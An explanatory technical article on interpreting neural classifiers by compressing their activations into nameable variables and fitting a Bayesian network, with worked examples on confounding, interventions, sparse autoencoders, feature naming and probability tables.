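# Explaining a Neural Classifier with a Bayesian Network Fitted to Its Internal Representations

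## What would a Bayesian network say about how a classifier reaches its answer?

A neural classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with a pedestrian and photographs without one. It learns from labelled examples, and what it learns is stored as thousands or millions of numbers that people cannot read as reasons. One proposed way to explain a classifier is to summarise its internal numbers in a small set of variables, preferably ones that a person can name, and connect them in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. This network is a simplified model of the classifier. A user can see which variables matter to the answer and compute how the answer would change if one of them took a different value.

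### Layers and activations

A typical classifier works in layers. The first layer receives the input, which for an image means the brightness of each pixel. Every later layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants known as biases, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write one such step as

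l_i = s_i(W_i l_{i−1} + b_i)

where l_i is the list of numbers in layer i, W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the biases and s_i is the non-linear function. A common choice for s_i, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer gives the right label for most of the examples. After that they stay fixed.

The units in a layer are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is called its activation. A layer's activations form a vector that represents the input inside the network. This vector, or a compressed version of it, is called an embedding of the input.

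*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier of handwritten digits that is small enough to describe in full. The first layer scans an image of 28 × 28 pixels with eight small filters and produces 5,408 activations. The next layer reduces these to 42, and the last has ten, one for each digit, which a final step converts into probabilities. The classifier reaches an accuracy of about 98% on validation images. It has 227,688 weights and biases, and classifiers for photographs are far larger. Even a full list of these values would not explain why the classifier labelled a particular image as a 7.

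### Graphs and probability tables

The nodes of a Bayesian network are random variables. Arrows join some of them, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B. Each node has a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values. Where the variables take only a few values, this is simply a list, the conditional probability table. The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every combination of values:

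P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The missing arrows simplify this formula. Once the values of a node's parents are known, the other variables that aren't downstream of the node add no information about it. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables would need 1,024 entries, one for each combination of values. If no variable has more than three parents, the conditional tables need at most 80 entries. One of the networks that Berthier and colleagues derive from their digit classifier has six nodes, each with the value 0 or 1. A typical entry gives a probability of 0.05 that a certain feature of the output layer is 0 when two features of the 42-neuron layer have the values 1 and 0.

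A smaller example with made-up numbers shows what we can and cannot learn from such tables. Suppose a classifier labels street photographs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and half of the photographs are dark. One of its hidden features, a variable computed from a layer's activations, switches on when the classifier detects a head. The Bayesian network's three variables are darkness, the head feature and the classifier's output. An arrow runs from darkness to the head feature because heads are harder to detect in the dark. A second arrow runs from darkness straight to the output because darkness also hides other things that affect the output, such as the outline of a body. A third runs from the head feature to the output.

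| | Light photograph | Dark photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the head feature is on | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of "pedestrian" with the head feature on | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "pedestrian" with the head feature off | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The classifier always gives the same photograph the same label. The 0.9 means that it labels nine in ten light photographs with a detected head as "pedestrian". The rest differ in some way that the three variables leave out.

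### Observing, intervening and asking about one case

The simplest use of the tables is to observe one variable and predict another. Light photographs with the head feature on make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total, and dark ones 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A photograph with the head feature on is therefore light with probability 0.8, and the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. For photographs with the feature off, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is 0.64 lower.

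The head feature accounts for only 0.40 of that 0.64 difference. It raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.5 to 0.9 in light photographs and from 0.1 to 0.5 in dark ones. The remaining 0.24 comes from the lighting, because detected heads are more common in light photographs, and light photographs are more often labelled "pedestrian" whether or not a head is detected. Lighting is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the head feature and the label.

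An intervention removes the confounding. Imagine that an engineer reaches into the classifier and switches the head feature on for every photograph, whatever it shows. The notation for this is do(head on). In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from darkness to the head feature, because the engineer now decides the feature's value and the lighting does not. Half of the photographs are still dark, so the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Switching the feature off everywhere gives 0.30, and the difference is the correct 0.40. In general form, with H for the head feature, Y for the output and d for the two states of the lighting:

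P(Y | H) = Σ_d P(Y | H, d) P(d | H)

P(Y | do(H)) = Σ_d P(Y | H, d) P(d)

Only the last factor differs. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who set out these distinctions, gives the second formula for any three variables connected in this way. He warns that when all three arrows are present, observations of the three variables cannot confirm or refute the graph, so the answer depends entirely on having drawn the arrows correctly.

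Confounding can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, against 40% if no one were. The drug appears to help because doctors in the example mostly give it to patients with a natural resistance to the disease.

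Questions about a single case are even harder. If the head feature was off in a light photograph and the output was "no pedestrian", would the output have been "pedestrian" with the feature on? The tables don't determine the answer to this counterfactual question. Suppose that, of 100 light photographs, 50 come out as "pedestrian" with the head feature off and 90 with it on. Turning the feature on might leave those 50 unchanged and switch 40 of the other 50 to "pedestrian", in which case the probability for the photograph in question is 40/50, or 0.8. It might instead switch all of the other 50 to "pedestrian" and ten of the original 50 to "no pedestrian". The total would still be 90, so the same tables would fit, but the probability would be 1.

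Deciding between them requires the rule that turns the head feature and everything else about a photograph into an output. Pearl argues that counterfactuals in general require structural equations, which state how each variable follows from its causes, or at least some knowledge of those equations' properties. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions, and that the results of interventions almost never determine the answers to counterfactual questions. In their drug example, only about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it, a figure very different from the observational and interventional ones.

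An engineer can rerun a photograph through a classifier with one feature altered to see whether the answer for that photograph changes, whereas a doctor can't rerun a dead patient's treatment. But this result comes from the classifier, and the Bayesian network's tables alone don't contain it.

### From input to concepts to output

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) applied these methods to image classifiers in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They worked at Charles River Analytics, with funding from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Gunning and Aha (2019) write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency launched the programme in May 2017 for people who have to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of its recommendations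 to pursue. The company's project, CAMEL, looks inside a model for concepts from the user's domain, includes or removes those concepts in experiments, and builds a causal model from the results.

Harradon and colleagues (2018) want a user to be able to follow a chain of effects from the input to low-level features, then to concepts that people recognise, and finally to the output. They argue that explanations must be causal models. Saying that a network recognised a pedestrian because of a head, for example, implies that removing the head from the picture would change the probability of "pedestrian". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) more cautiously call causal explanation the right pattern for many purposes. The approach needs only this weaker claim. An engineer who wants to repair a misclassification has to know what to change, and so does a lender who must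 justify a credit score to a regulator.

Harradon and colleagues want users to be able to ask how probable it is that a car would have turned right had there been no pedestrian in the image. They call such queries counterfactual, but they compute do() probabilities, which are interventional in Pearl's terms. A Bayesian network with correct causal arrows can supply do() probabilities but not, in general, the probability that a particular car would have turned right on a particular occasion had the pedestrian been absent.

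### Why the nodes are not neurons

The classifier is already an exact causal model of itself. Each neuron is a variable, the weights determine how it depends on the neurons before it, and an engineer can set any neuron's value and record the effect. Harradon and colleagues accept that this model is technically correct. Geiger and colleagues likewise observe that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. But these facts are not in human terms. Most people cannot use a report that some numbered neuron caused the label "pedestrian", and a user who can change only single neurons cannot find out what the pedestrian's head contributes to that label.

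Many neurons cannot be named after a single concept, because they respond to several unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the basic ideas of research on the internals of neural networks. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons that help represent other concepts, so sorting the neurons into separate groups does not solve the problem.

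Harradon and colleagues also argue that a network's individual activations have no special standing as units of explanation. One can insert two extra layers into a classifier and choose their weights so that the second exactly undoes the first. The activations between the two can then be any of a vast range of mixtures of the old activations, yet the output stays the same. They therefore compress the activations into new variables and use those as the nodes of the Bayesian network.

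Ideally, the method's concept variables should meet two conditions. The model built on concepts should give the same joint probabilities of inputs and outputs as the model built on neurons, and both models should respond in the same way to changes in the input. For example, if someone paints over the head in a photograph, the probability of "pedestrian" should change by the same amount in both.

These conditions don't guarantee that a model is readable, since the neurons themselves satisfy both perfectly. They also concern only inputs and outputs. Suppose a hidden feature tracks heads without error, but the later layers ignore it because they get the same information by another route. A model with an arrow from that feature to the output would correctly predict the effect of every change to the photograph, but would be wrong about what happens when an engineer switches the feature itself,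 which is the do(head on) question from the example above. Finding out whether a fitted network answers that question correctly requires testing it on the classifier.

### Bayesian neural networks and heatmaps

When researchers fit a Bayesian network to a classifier, they leave the classifier's weights alone and assign probabilities to features and outputs. This is easy to confuse with a Bayesian neural network, in which, according to Jospin and colleagues, the weights themselves have probability distributions: a prior before training and a posterior after it. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights from the posterior and combines their outputs. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), for instance, uses 100 draws. When the outputs agree, the uncertainty is low. This helps a user judge how far to rely on a prediction, but the network's layers are still unreadable, and every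 weight now has a spread as well as a typical value.

Heatmaps are the more serious alternative, since they are also meant to explain a given answer. A heatmap colours each pixel of an image by its relevance to the output. Grad-CAM, a well-known method, uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Harradon and colleagues object that this measure holds only in the small region where the network is almost linear, and removing a head is a large change. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output, dividing it among the pixels. Harradon and colleagues also object that these shares do not correspond to any explicit intervention.

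A second limitation, noted in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), is that standard heatmaps show where in an image a model attends but not what it picks up there. A bright patch at the top of a figure could stand for a head, a hat or the contrast with the sky. *ConEx* draws a separate map for each concept, such as "yellow beak". It weights each concept by blanking out the region where the concept appears and measuring the relative fall in the probability of the class. Because this method intervenes on the input, the 2018 objection applies to it much less strongly.

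However, ConEx scores each concept against the class without connecting the concepts to one another. Its scores would not show that darkness lowers the probability of "pedestrian" both by suppressing the head feature and by a second route. A Bayesian network represents both routes with arrows.

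## How are a network's activations turned into a few variables that people can name?

In the street-photograph example, the head feature was given. A real classifier supplies only activations, thousands of them even in a small network, and someone has to compute a few variables from them before connecting anything with arrows. Harradon and colleagues do this with small neural networks placed inside the classifier. Berthier and colleagues use older statistical methods, and researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders. None of these methods needs anyone to label heads in advance, but a person has to work out afterwards what each variable represents, and may get it wrong.

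### Compressing a layer with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. In Harradon and colleagues' method, the input is the activations of one layer of an image classifier, and the parts of the code are the candidate concepts. The code should be small enough for a person to inspect, and each part should respond to a connected area of the image with a consistent look. The code as a whole should keep all the information the classifier needs for its task.

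Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, which are numbers that measure how far the autoencoder falls short of each aim. Let a stand for the layer's activations, c for the encoder, d for the decoder and r for the rest of the classifier, from that layer to the output probabilities. Two of the losses are then

L_shallow = |d(c(a)) − a|₁

L_deep = KL( r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a))) )

The shallow loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt activations. To compute the deep loss, the program runs the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers and compares the resulting probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q). This is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they move apart. If the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the version with the autoencoder gives it 0.8, the deep loss is about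 0.04. If the second probability falls to 0.5, the loss is about 0.37.

The two losses can rank the same autoencoders in opposite orders. Suppose a layer has two activations and the later layers use only the first. An autoencoder that rebuilds the first perfectly but misses the second by 5 has a shallow loss of 5 and a deep loss of zero. Another that misses each by 0.5 has a shallow loss of 1, but its error in the first activation may change the label. Harradon and colleagues want to explain the label, so they weight the deep loss far more heavily. The code can then leave out details that the later layers don't use, which makes room for more readable features.

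A separate loss encourages readable features. One of its terms pushes most of the code towards zero. Another, called total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring positions, so it favours smooth patches over speckle. Together with a cross-entropy term, they are meant to produce smooth features that are independent of one another. None of these terms refers to specific concepts, such as heads or feet. The authors set the weights by looking at the results and adjusting by factors of ten until the output seemed reasonable, which took one or two rounds per dataset. Human judgement about what looks like a concept therefore shaped the features before anyone named them.

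The authors train the autoencoders one at a time, starting with the shallowest chosen layer. They insert each trained autoencoder into the classifier and train the next one on the activations that now come through it. They end up with three or four autoencoders, spaced evenly through the convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters and preserve its layout. The deep loss is especially useful in the early layers, which detect simple things such as edges. No simple formula could predict "pedestrian" from edges, so the practical way to check whether a code has kept the necessary information is to run the rest of the classifier on it.

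### Why rebuilding the activations is not enough

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) had already attached such a module to a trained bird classifier in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. Their module compresses one late layer of 4,096 neurons into five features. It explains one class at a time, for instance "European goldfinch" against all other birds, and a weighted sum of the five features has to reproduce the classifier's score for that class.

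If the features only had to reproduce the score, a single feature could copy it exactly and explain nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore also require the features to reconstruct the layer's activations, which a copy of the score cannot do. But if the module had to reconstruct every activation, it would use up its five features on activations unrelated to goldfinches. The penalty for each activation is therefore log(1 + qQ), where Q is its average squared error over the training images and q is a constant. The logarithm rises more slowly as the error grows, so the module can leave some activations unreconstructed with little added penalty. Another term discourages features that duplicate one another.

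The experiments tested how much the first requirement matters by replacing the classifier's score for a species with the module's approximation and checking whether the predicted species changed. The prediction stayed the same for 99.99% of test images, compared with 69.28% for an ordinary autoencoder trained only to rebuild the activations. On photographs of rooms the gap was narrower, 94.79% against 88.42%, so the effect of ignoring the output depends on the task.

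Picking out existing neurons did not work well either. In a sample of 30 species, selections averaging 232 neurons missed the classifier's score by about 1.03 on test images. Five computed features missed it by 0.17 on average over all 200 species. This supports building new variables from many neurons instead of using a few neurons as nodes.

Harradon and colleagues changed this design to compress several layers, so that the features can form a chain from input to output. They also check the output by running the classifier's own later layers instead of using a weighted sum. The bird results support their heavy weighting of the deep loss, but Harradon and colleagues do not report what happens to their own features without it.

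### From a feature image to a yes-or-no variable

At this stage each feature is still a small grid in which every cell holds the strength of the feature in one part of the photograph. A node with a probability table needs a single value from a short list, so Harradon and colleagues reduce the grid further. They first drop the features whose values hardly vary, since the sparsity term leaves many grids at zero for every photograph. They then average each remaining grid (mean-pooling) and sort the averages into two bins.

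Averaging a grid of activations discards location. A four-by-four grid with an 8 in one cell and zeros elsewhere has an average of 0.5 wherever the 8 is, and so does a grid with 0.5 in every cell. The resulting node can represent the presence of a head, but not a head above a pair of shoulders, and one clear head can give it the same value as a weak response all over the picture. The authors pooled the grids to keep the Bayesian network tractable, because its probability tables grow quickly with the number of variables and values, and they intended to improve on this step.

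Sorting the averages into two bins then discards most of the remaining information about strength. An average just above the cut counts the same as one far above it. The paper reports that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under the fitted network. This is weak support for using only two, because coarser bins automatically raise that probability. With a single bin, every image would fall into it with probability 1. The paper describes no correction for this effect and no rule for placing the cut.

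### Component scores and intervals

Berthier and colleagues replace the autoencoders with linear projection. Each hidden feature is a constant plus a weighted sum of a layer's values just before the non-linear function is applied. They chose linear features partly because they also wanted to compute new test images for a given feature value, which linear formulas make practical.

Two standard methods supply the weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the layer's values vary most across the training images, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds weighted sums that are as statistically independent as possible. It computes them all together, and their directions need not be at right angles.

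Suppose a layer has three neurons whose average values over the training images are (3, 1, 2), and the first principal component has the weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). One image produces the values (6, 1, 2). Subtracting the averages leaves (3, 0, 0), and the weighted sum, 2/3 × 3 = 2, is the image's component score. If the boundary between two intervals lies at −1, the score falls into the upper interval, and the node in the Bayesian network takes the value 1.

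Another image with the values (3, 1, 8) differs from the average by (0, 0, 6), so its score is also 1/3 × 6 = 2. The first image differs from the average in one neuron and the second in another, but the node has the same value for both. A second component might separate them, but it would require another node.

The result also depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose eight training images have the scores −6, −5, −5, −4, −3, 1, 2 and 20. Berthier and colleagues describe three ways to choose the intervals, which would divide these scores as follows.

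| Method | Main boundary | Scores below | Scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals of equal width | 7 | −6, −5, −5, −4, −3, 1, 2 | 20 |
| Two intervals with equal counts | −3.5 | −6, −5, −5, −4 | −3, 1, 2, 20 |
| Cut at a dip in the density | about −1 | −6, −5, −5, −4, −3 | 1, 2, 20 |

With equal widths, one extreme image ends up alone in an interval. Equal counts avoid this but separate the images at −4 and −3, which are nearly alike on this feature. The density method fits a smooth curve to the scores to estimate how common each value is, and cuts where the curve dips markedly. It also cuts wherever the curve crosses a chosen minimum, so the empty stretch between 2 and 20 would probably become a separate interval. A later image that falls there is unlike the training images on this feature. The two simpler methods identify unusual images with an extra open-ended interval below the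 lowest training score and another above the highest.

None of these rules uses the labels, so a boundary can split a group of images that the classifier treats identically, and one interval can contain two groups that it treats differently.

PCA has a similar weakness, because it ranks directions by how much the values vary, not by how much the later layers use them. A layer's values might vary mostly with the brightness of the scene, which later layers cancel out, while a small variation decides between two species of bird. In effect, PCA minimises a squared-error version of the shallow loss and has no counterpart to the deep loss. The 69.28% that Qi and colleagues measured for an autoencoder with the same one-sided aim is a reason for caution about PCA, though their autoencoder was non-linear and the classifier was different.

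Berthier and colleagues encountered the loss of precision when they computed test images. An image generated to fall in a particular interval often fell outside it, and could even be further from it than the starting image. They attributed this to the approximations in the feature mapping, so they kept a new image only if it improved on the old one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Research on language models has favoured a third source of variables, the sparse autoencoder. It also rebuilds activations from a code, but the code is longer than the list of activations. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines autoencoders that turn 768 activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 24,576 features. The code is compressed in the sense that only a few features are active for any one input.

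The longer code is a response to polysemantic neurons. When a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts must share neurons, whereas a code with many more entries has room for a separate entry for each. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, write the choice of a code as

minimise over z: ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

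Here h is the vector of activations, each column of W is the direction of one feature, and z is the code. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which favors codes with few active features. Some versions, known as TopK, keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

Building a Bayesian network from these features still requires choosing a handful out of many thousands. A common way to choose is by contrast, comparing each feature's activations on two sets of inputs and keeping the features with the largest difference. A sparse autoencoder for text produces a separate code for every token (a word or part of a word), so each feature's activations must also be summarized as one value for the whole passage. Ma and colleagues use the highest activation in the passage. This discards where and how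 often the feature appeared, much as mean-pooling discards the position of a head.

### Naming the features

Harradon and colleagues named their features by looking at photographs. For a given photograph and feature, they displayed the other photographs in the dataset whose grids for that feature were most similar, cell by cell. In the bird classifier, a feature from the shallowest autoencoder appeared to pick out heads, and one from the next autoencoder appeared to pick out body colour. In a pedestrian classifier, features from the fourth autoencoder appeared to correspond to feet and to the outline of a person. By their measure of causal effect, the outline had a considerable effect on the classifier's answer, while the feet had almost none.

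The authors chose these names by eye. The paper does not report how often the head feature is on in photographs with a visible head, or in photographs without one. We cannot calculate these rates from a row of similar pictures, because the row leaves out photographs where a head is visible but the feature is off. The authors left it to future work to connect labels such as "head" with the parts of the network that detect them.

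The name is also based on more information than the Bayesian network uses. The photographs used to choose it are similar across the whole grid, including the position of the bright patch, but the node records only which of two bins the grid's average falls into. Photographs with the same node value may therefore look far less alike than the ones used to choose the name.

The bird module can be checked more objectively because its dataset marks 15 body parts in each photograph. Qi and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's heatmap spreads over these parts and the background, with zero meaning that it stays within one part. Their features averaged 1.97, compared with 2.57 for a single heatmap for the whole answer, so the module did separate the evidence to some extent. But the features were no more confined to single parts than the raw neurons of the same layer, which also averaged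 1.97. Blurred heatmaps account for some of the spread, and a useful concept can cover several parts. One room feature that helped to identify bedrooms seemed to respond to rectangles in general.

Ma and colleagues tested the names given to sparse autoencoder features much more aggressively. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by choosing those that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Step-by-step reasoning also contains characteristic words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to those words would also be selected.

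The sparsity penalty in the formula above can favour words over the steps of reasoning. Suppose a reasoning passage moves the activations by 3 in the direction of "wait" and by 1 in each of nine other directions that reflect the steps of the argument. All ten directions are at right angles to each other, so the nine small movements have a combined length of √9 = 3, the same as the large one. With λ = 2, the best code shrinks every entry by 1, which leaves 2 for "wait" and zero for the other nine.

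Ma and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised case in which the small movements vary at random. If b² is their expected total squared length and they are spread over m directions, the code recovers on average at most

b² √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

When b = 3 and λ = 2, this limit is about 4.4 out of 9 for m = 9 and less than 0.01 out of 9 for m = 100. The authors present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, since it leaves out how a real autoencoder trains.

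The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, the authors picked the 100 features with the strongest contrast between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature, for example three single tokens, into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became measurably more active, including some that responded only weakly. In the main results, 23% to 66% responded strongly, shifting by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

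Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, was used to look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed this test. For each feature, it generated a hypothesis about what the feature responded to, then wrote non-reasoning passages that fitted the hypothesis and paraphrases of real reasoning. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

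A feature that usually tracks reasoning could still fail this test, because the search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may spread reasoning over many features, none of which tracks it alone. And a head is much more definite than reasoning, so we can infer little from the failure rate about how many visual features have the wrong name. But the evidence for a visual feature's name is weak in the same way. A feature that seems to detect heads might respond to any dark, round shape above a vertical edge. Photographs of footballs on posts and of people in wide hats would test this, as the inserted words and the paraphrases did for reasoning.

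Knowing a feature's correct name is not enough to know its role in the model. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, whose names are hardly in doubt. Deleting such a feature significantly lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder tested. But the consequences depended on how the autoencoder had been trained. On the same language model, features from two families of autoencoders were important to the output, while those from a third, LlamaScope, were largely redundant. When a LlamaScope feature was deleted, the word's rank among the model's predictions recovered to within a factor of two in 96% to 98% of cases. Two Bayesian networks for one model could therefore contain nodes with the same name but very different effects.

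### Why the data cannot settle the choice of variables

Better training would not remove this dependence on the autoencoder, because many sets of variables can fit the same data equally well. Suppose that the size of the head, z₁, and the brightness of the scene, z₂, are independent and that both follow a standard bell curve. Now define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder can convert them back into head size and brightness and produce exactly the same images as before, so no one can tell from the images, however many there are, which pair is right. The choice still matters for an explanation, because changing u alone alters both head size and brightness.

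*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this also holds beyond bell curves. Any set of two or more independent continuous variables can be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old one. A method that works only from the images therefore cannot distinguish the original variables from these mixtures without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

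Harradon and colleagues make an assumption of this kind by using losses that favor smooth and sparse features. This assumption narrows the choice of variables, but it need not lead to the ones a person would name. They suggest variational autoencoders as a next step, in which the code's entries are random variables and training pushes them towards a simple distribution. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods of this type. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images with known factors, such as shape and position, and scored how well each model separated those factors.

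The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and the strength of the term that encourages separation together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. The authors found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. Settings that had worked well on one dataset and measure did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials when both were new. The images were much simpler than street scenes, so there is little reason to expect better results with pedestrians.

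Stronger assumptions can make the variables unique, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) brings several such results under one theory. In ICA, the concepts are unique apart from their order and scale if they are independent, at most one of them follows a bell curve, and the activations are a linear mixture of them that loses no information. This guarantee doesn't cover the example with u and v because both variables follow bell curves.

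For sparse codes, the guarantee again requires a linear mixture, and each input may involve at most s concepts. In addition, no direction in any group of 2s may be a linear combination of the others. If s is 20, for example, this must hold for every group of 40 directions. Sparse autoencoders as usually formulated do not impose this condition, and Squires and Ravikumar cite earlier findings that the same autoencoder can learn very different features when trained with different random seeds.

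These guarantees assume that data are unlimited and that the activations have the required structure. Photographs make the second condition hard to meet. A picture with a head in it usually contains the outline of a body too, so two of the concepts that a user would most like to see are far from independent. Even a unique set of variables could consist of things that nobody has a word for.

### What human labels add and cost

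People can label images with the concepts they care about, which fixes the meaning of each variable in advance. Labels also make a variable's name testable, because anyone can count how often the variable agrees with them.

Labelling data with concepts takes a lot of work. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) uses a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, each labelled for 312 concepts such as "green back", which makes nearly 3.7 million judgements for a single subject. Labels also limit an explanation to what people already know. Qi and colleagues deliberately did without them so that their method could be used in fields where a network may have found distinctions that human experts have not.

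A less obvious problem is that labels can be systematically wrong. Bahadori and Heckerman compared two ways of predicting each label, from the photograph and from the bird's species. If a concept such as back colour is a property of the species, the species should predict its label well. However, the photograph predicted the label better for 112 of the 312 concepts. Random noise can produce this result, but so can a confounder such as the light in the scene, which affects both the photograph and the annotator's judgement. The concepts with the largest gaps were colours.

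An annotator marked a pelagic cormorant in one photograph as definitely having a green back and a green upper tail, a score of 1 for each. The averages for the species are 0.12 and 0.07. Bahadori and Heckerman attribute the mistake to the picture's colour and reflections. A feature trained on such labels would partly detect green light, and an explanation citing the bird's green back would be false.

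The correction replaces each label with its average for the species and trains a network to predict that average from the photograph. For the cormorant, the result was 0.11 for the back and 0.16 for the tail. The idea comes from instrumental variables in statistics. Here, the species serves as a quantity related to the concept but not to the lighting. In a classifier that works through labelled concepts, the correction raised the share of photographs with the right species among the top five guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%.

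The correction treats every difference between birds of one species as noise or context, so it would erase real differences such as that between male and female plumage. It also needs many classes. In a pedestrian classifier with only two, every photograph of a pedestrian would receive the same average value for "head visible", and the corrected concept would just repeat the class.

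## Where do the arrows and probabilities come from?

Once the hidden features are yes-or-no variables, the Bayesian network still needs arrows and probabilities. The arrows can come from the classifier's design, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before, or statistical methods can infer them from recorded data. Harradon et al. and Berthier et al. both take the arrows from the design and estimate only the probabilities from data. Using the design is safer for a classifier, but it works less well for compressed features than for neurons.

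### Arrows from the order of the layers

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) treats an ordinary layered classifier as a causal model with arrows from each layer to the next. It also shows that a hidden neuron can be removed from the model by drawing arrows from its parents to its children. Removing all the hidden neurons leaves arrows straight from the inputs to the outputs. A Bayesian network can skip layers for the same reason. If a researcher models only the third and sixth layers, the sixth still depends only on the third, because layers four and five add no other input.

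Berthier and colleagues carry this pattern over from neurons to features. If F_i is the set of features from the i-th of K modelled layers, their set of arrows is

E = (F₁ × F₂) ∪ (F₂ × F₃) ∪ … ∪ (F_{K−1} × F_K)

where × forms every possible pair. Each feature therefore has all the features of the previous modelled layer as parents, and no others. Their six-node network for handwritten digits has two features in each of three layers, which makes eight arrows.

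Connecting everything may add unnecessary arrows, but they do little harm. If a parent has no influence, the rows of the table that differ only in that parent will contain roughly the same probabilities. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, because it rules out an influence. The drawback of full connection is that the tables grow exponentially with the number of parents.

### Filling in a table

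Berthier and colleagues run a set of images through the classifier and note which interval each feature falls into. Each entry in a conditional probability table is then a proportion. For a feature f, an interval k and a combination c of its parents' intervals,

P(f in k | c) = (images with c and with f in k) / (images with c)

Features in the first modelled layer have no parents, so their entries are simply shares of all the images.

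Suppose a head feature has two parents, one for round patches and one for vertical edges, and a researcher has 200 photographs. Made-up counts might look like this:

| Round patch | Vertical edge | Photographs | Head feature on | Proportion | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| off | on | 46 | 23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| on | on | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| on | off | 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |

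The last column shows the effect of smoothing, which here adds two imaginary photographs to every row, one with the head feature on and one with it off. The rows with many photographs hardly change. The third row has only four photographs, and its estimate falls from 4/4 to a more cautious 5/6. The 0.50 in the last row comes entirely from the imaginary photographs, so it carries no information about the classifier.

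Whether to smooth depends on the purpose. Berthier and colleagues also use the zeros to detect unusual inputs. In the unsmoothed table, a new photograph with both parents on and the head feature off has probability zero, so their method would flag it as an outlier. They prove that no image used to fill the tables can be flagged this way. With smoothing, no photograph would have probability zero, so the method would need a threshold instead. For an explanation, smoothing is usually better, because an unsmoothed 1.00 looks like a firm rule even when it comes from four photographs.

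### Switching features off at random

Counting works only for combinations that occur in the data, and few photographs show a head without the outline of a body. Harradon and colleagues therefore add interventions to their data. They run training images through the classifier with the autoencoders in place. At each autoencoder, they set each feature's grid to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and run the remaining layers on the decoded result. They record which features they zeroed and the values of all downstream features. After the usual averaging and binning, they fit the tables to the whole dataset.

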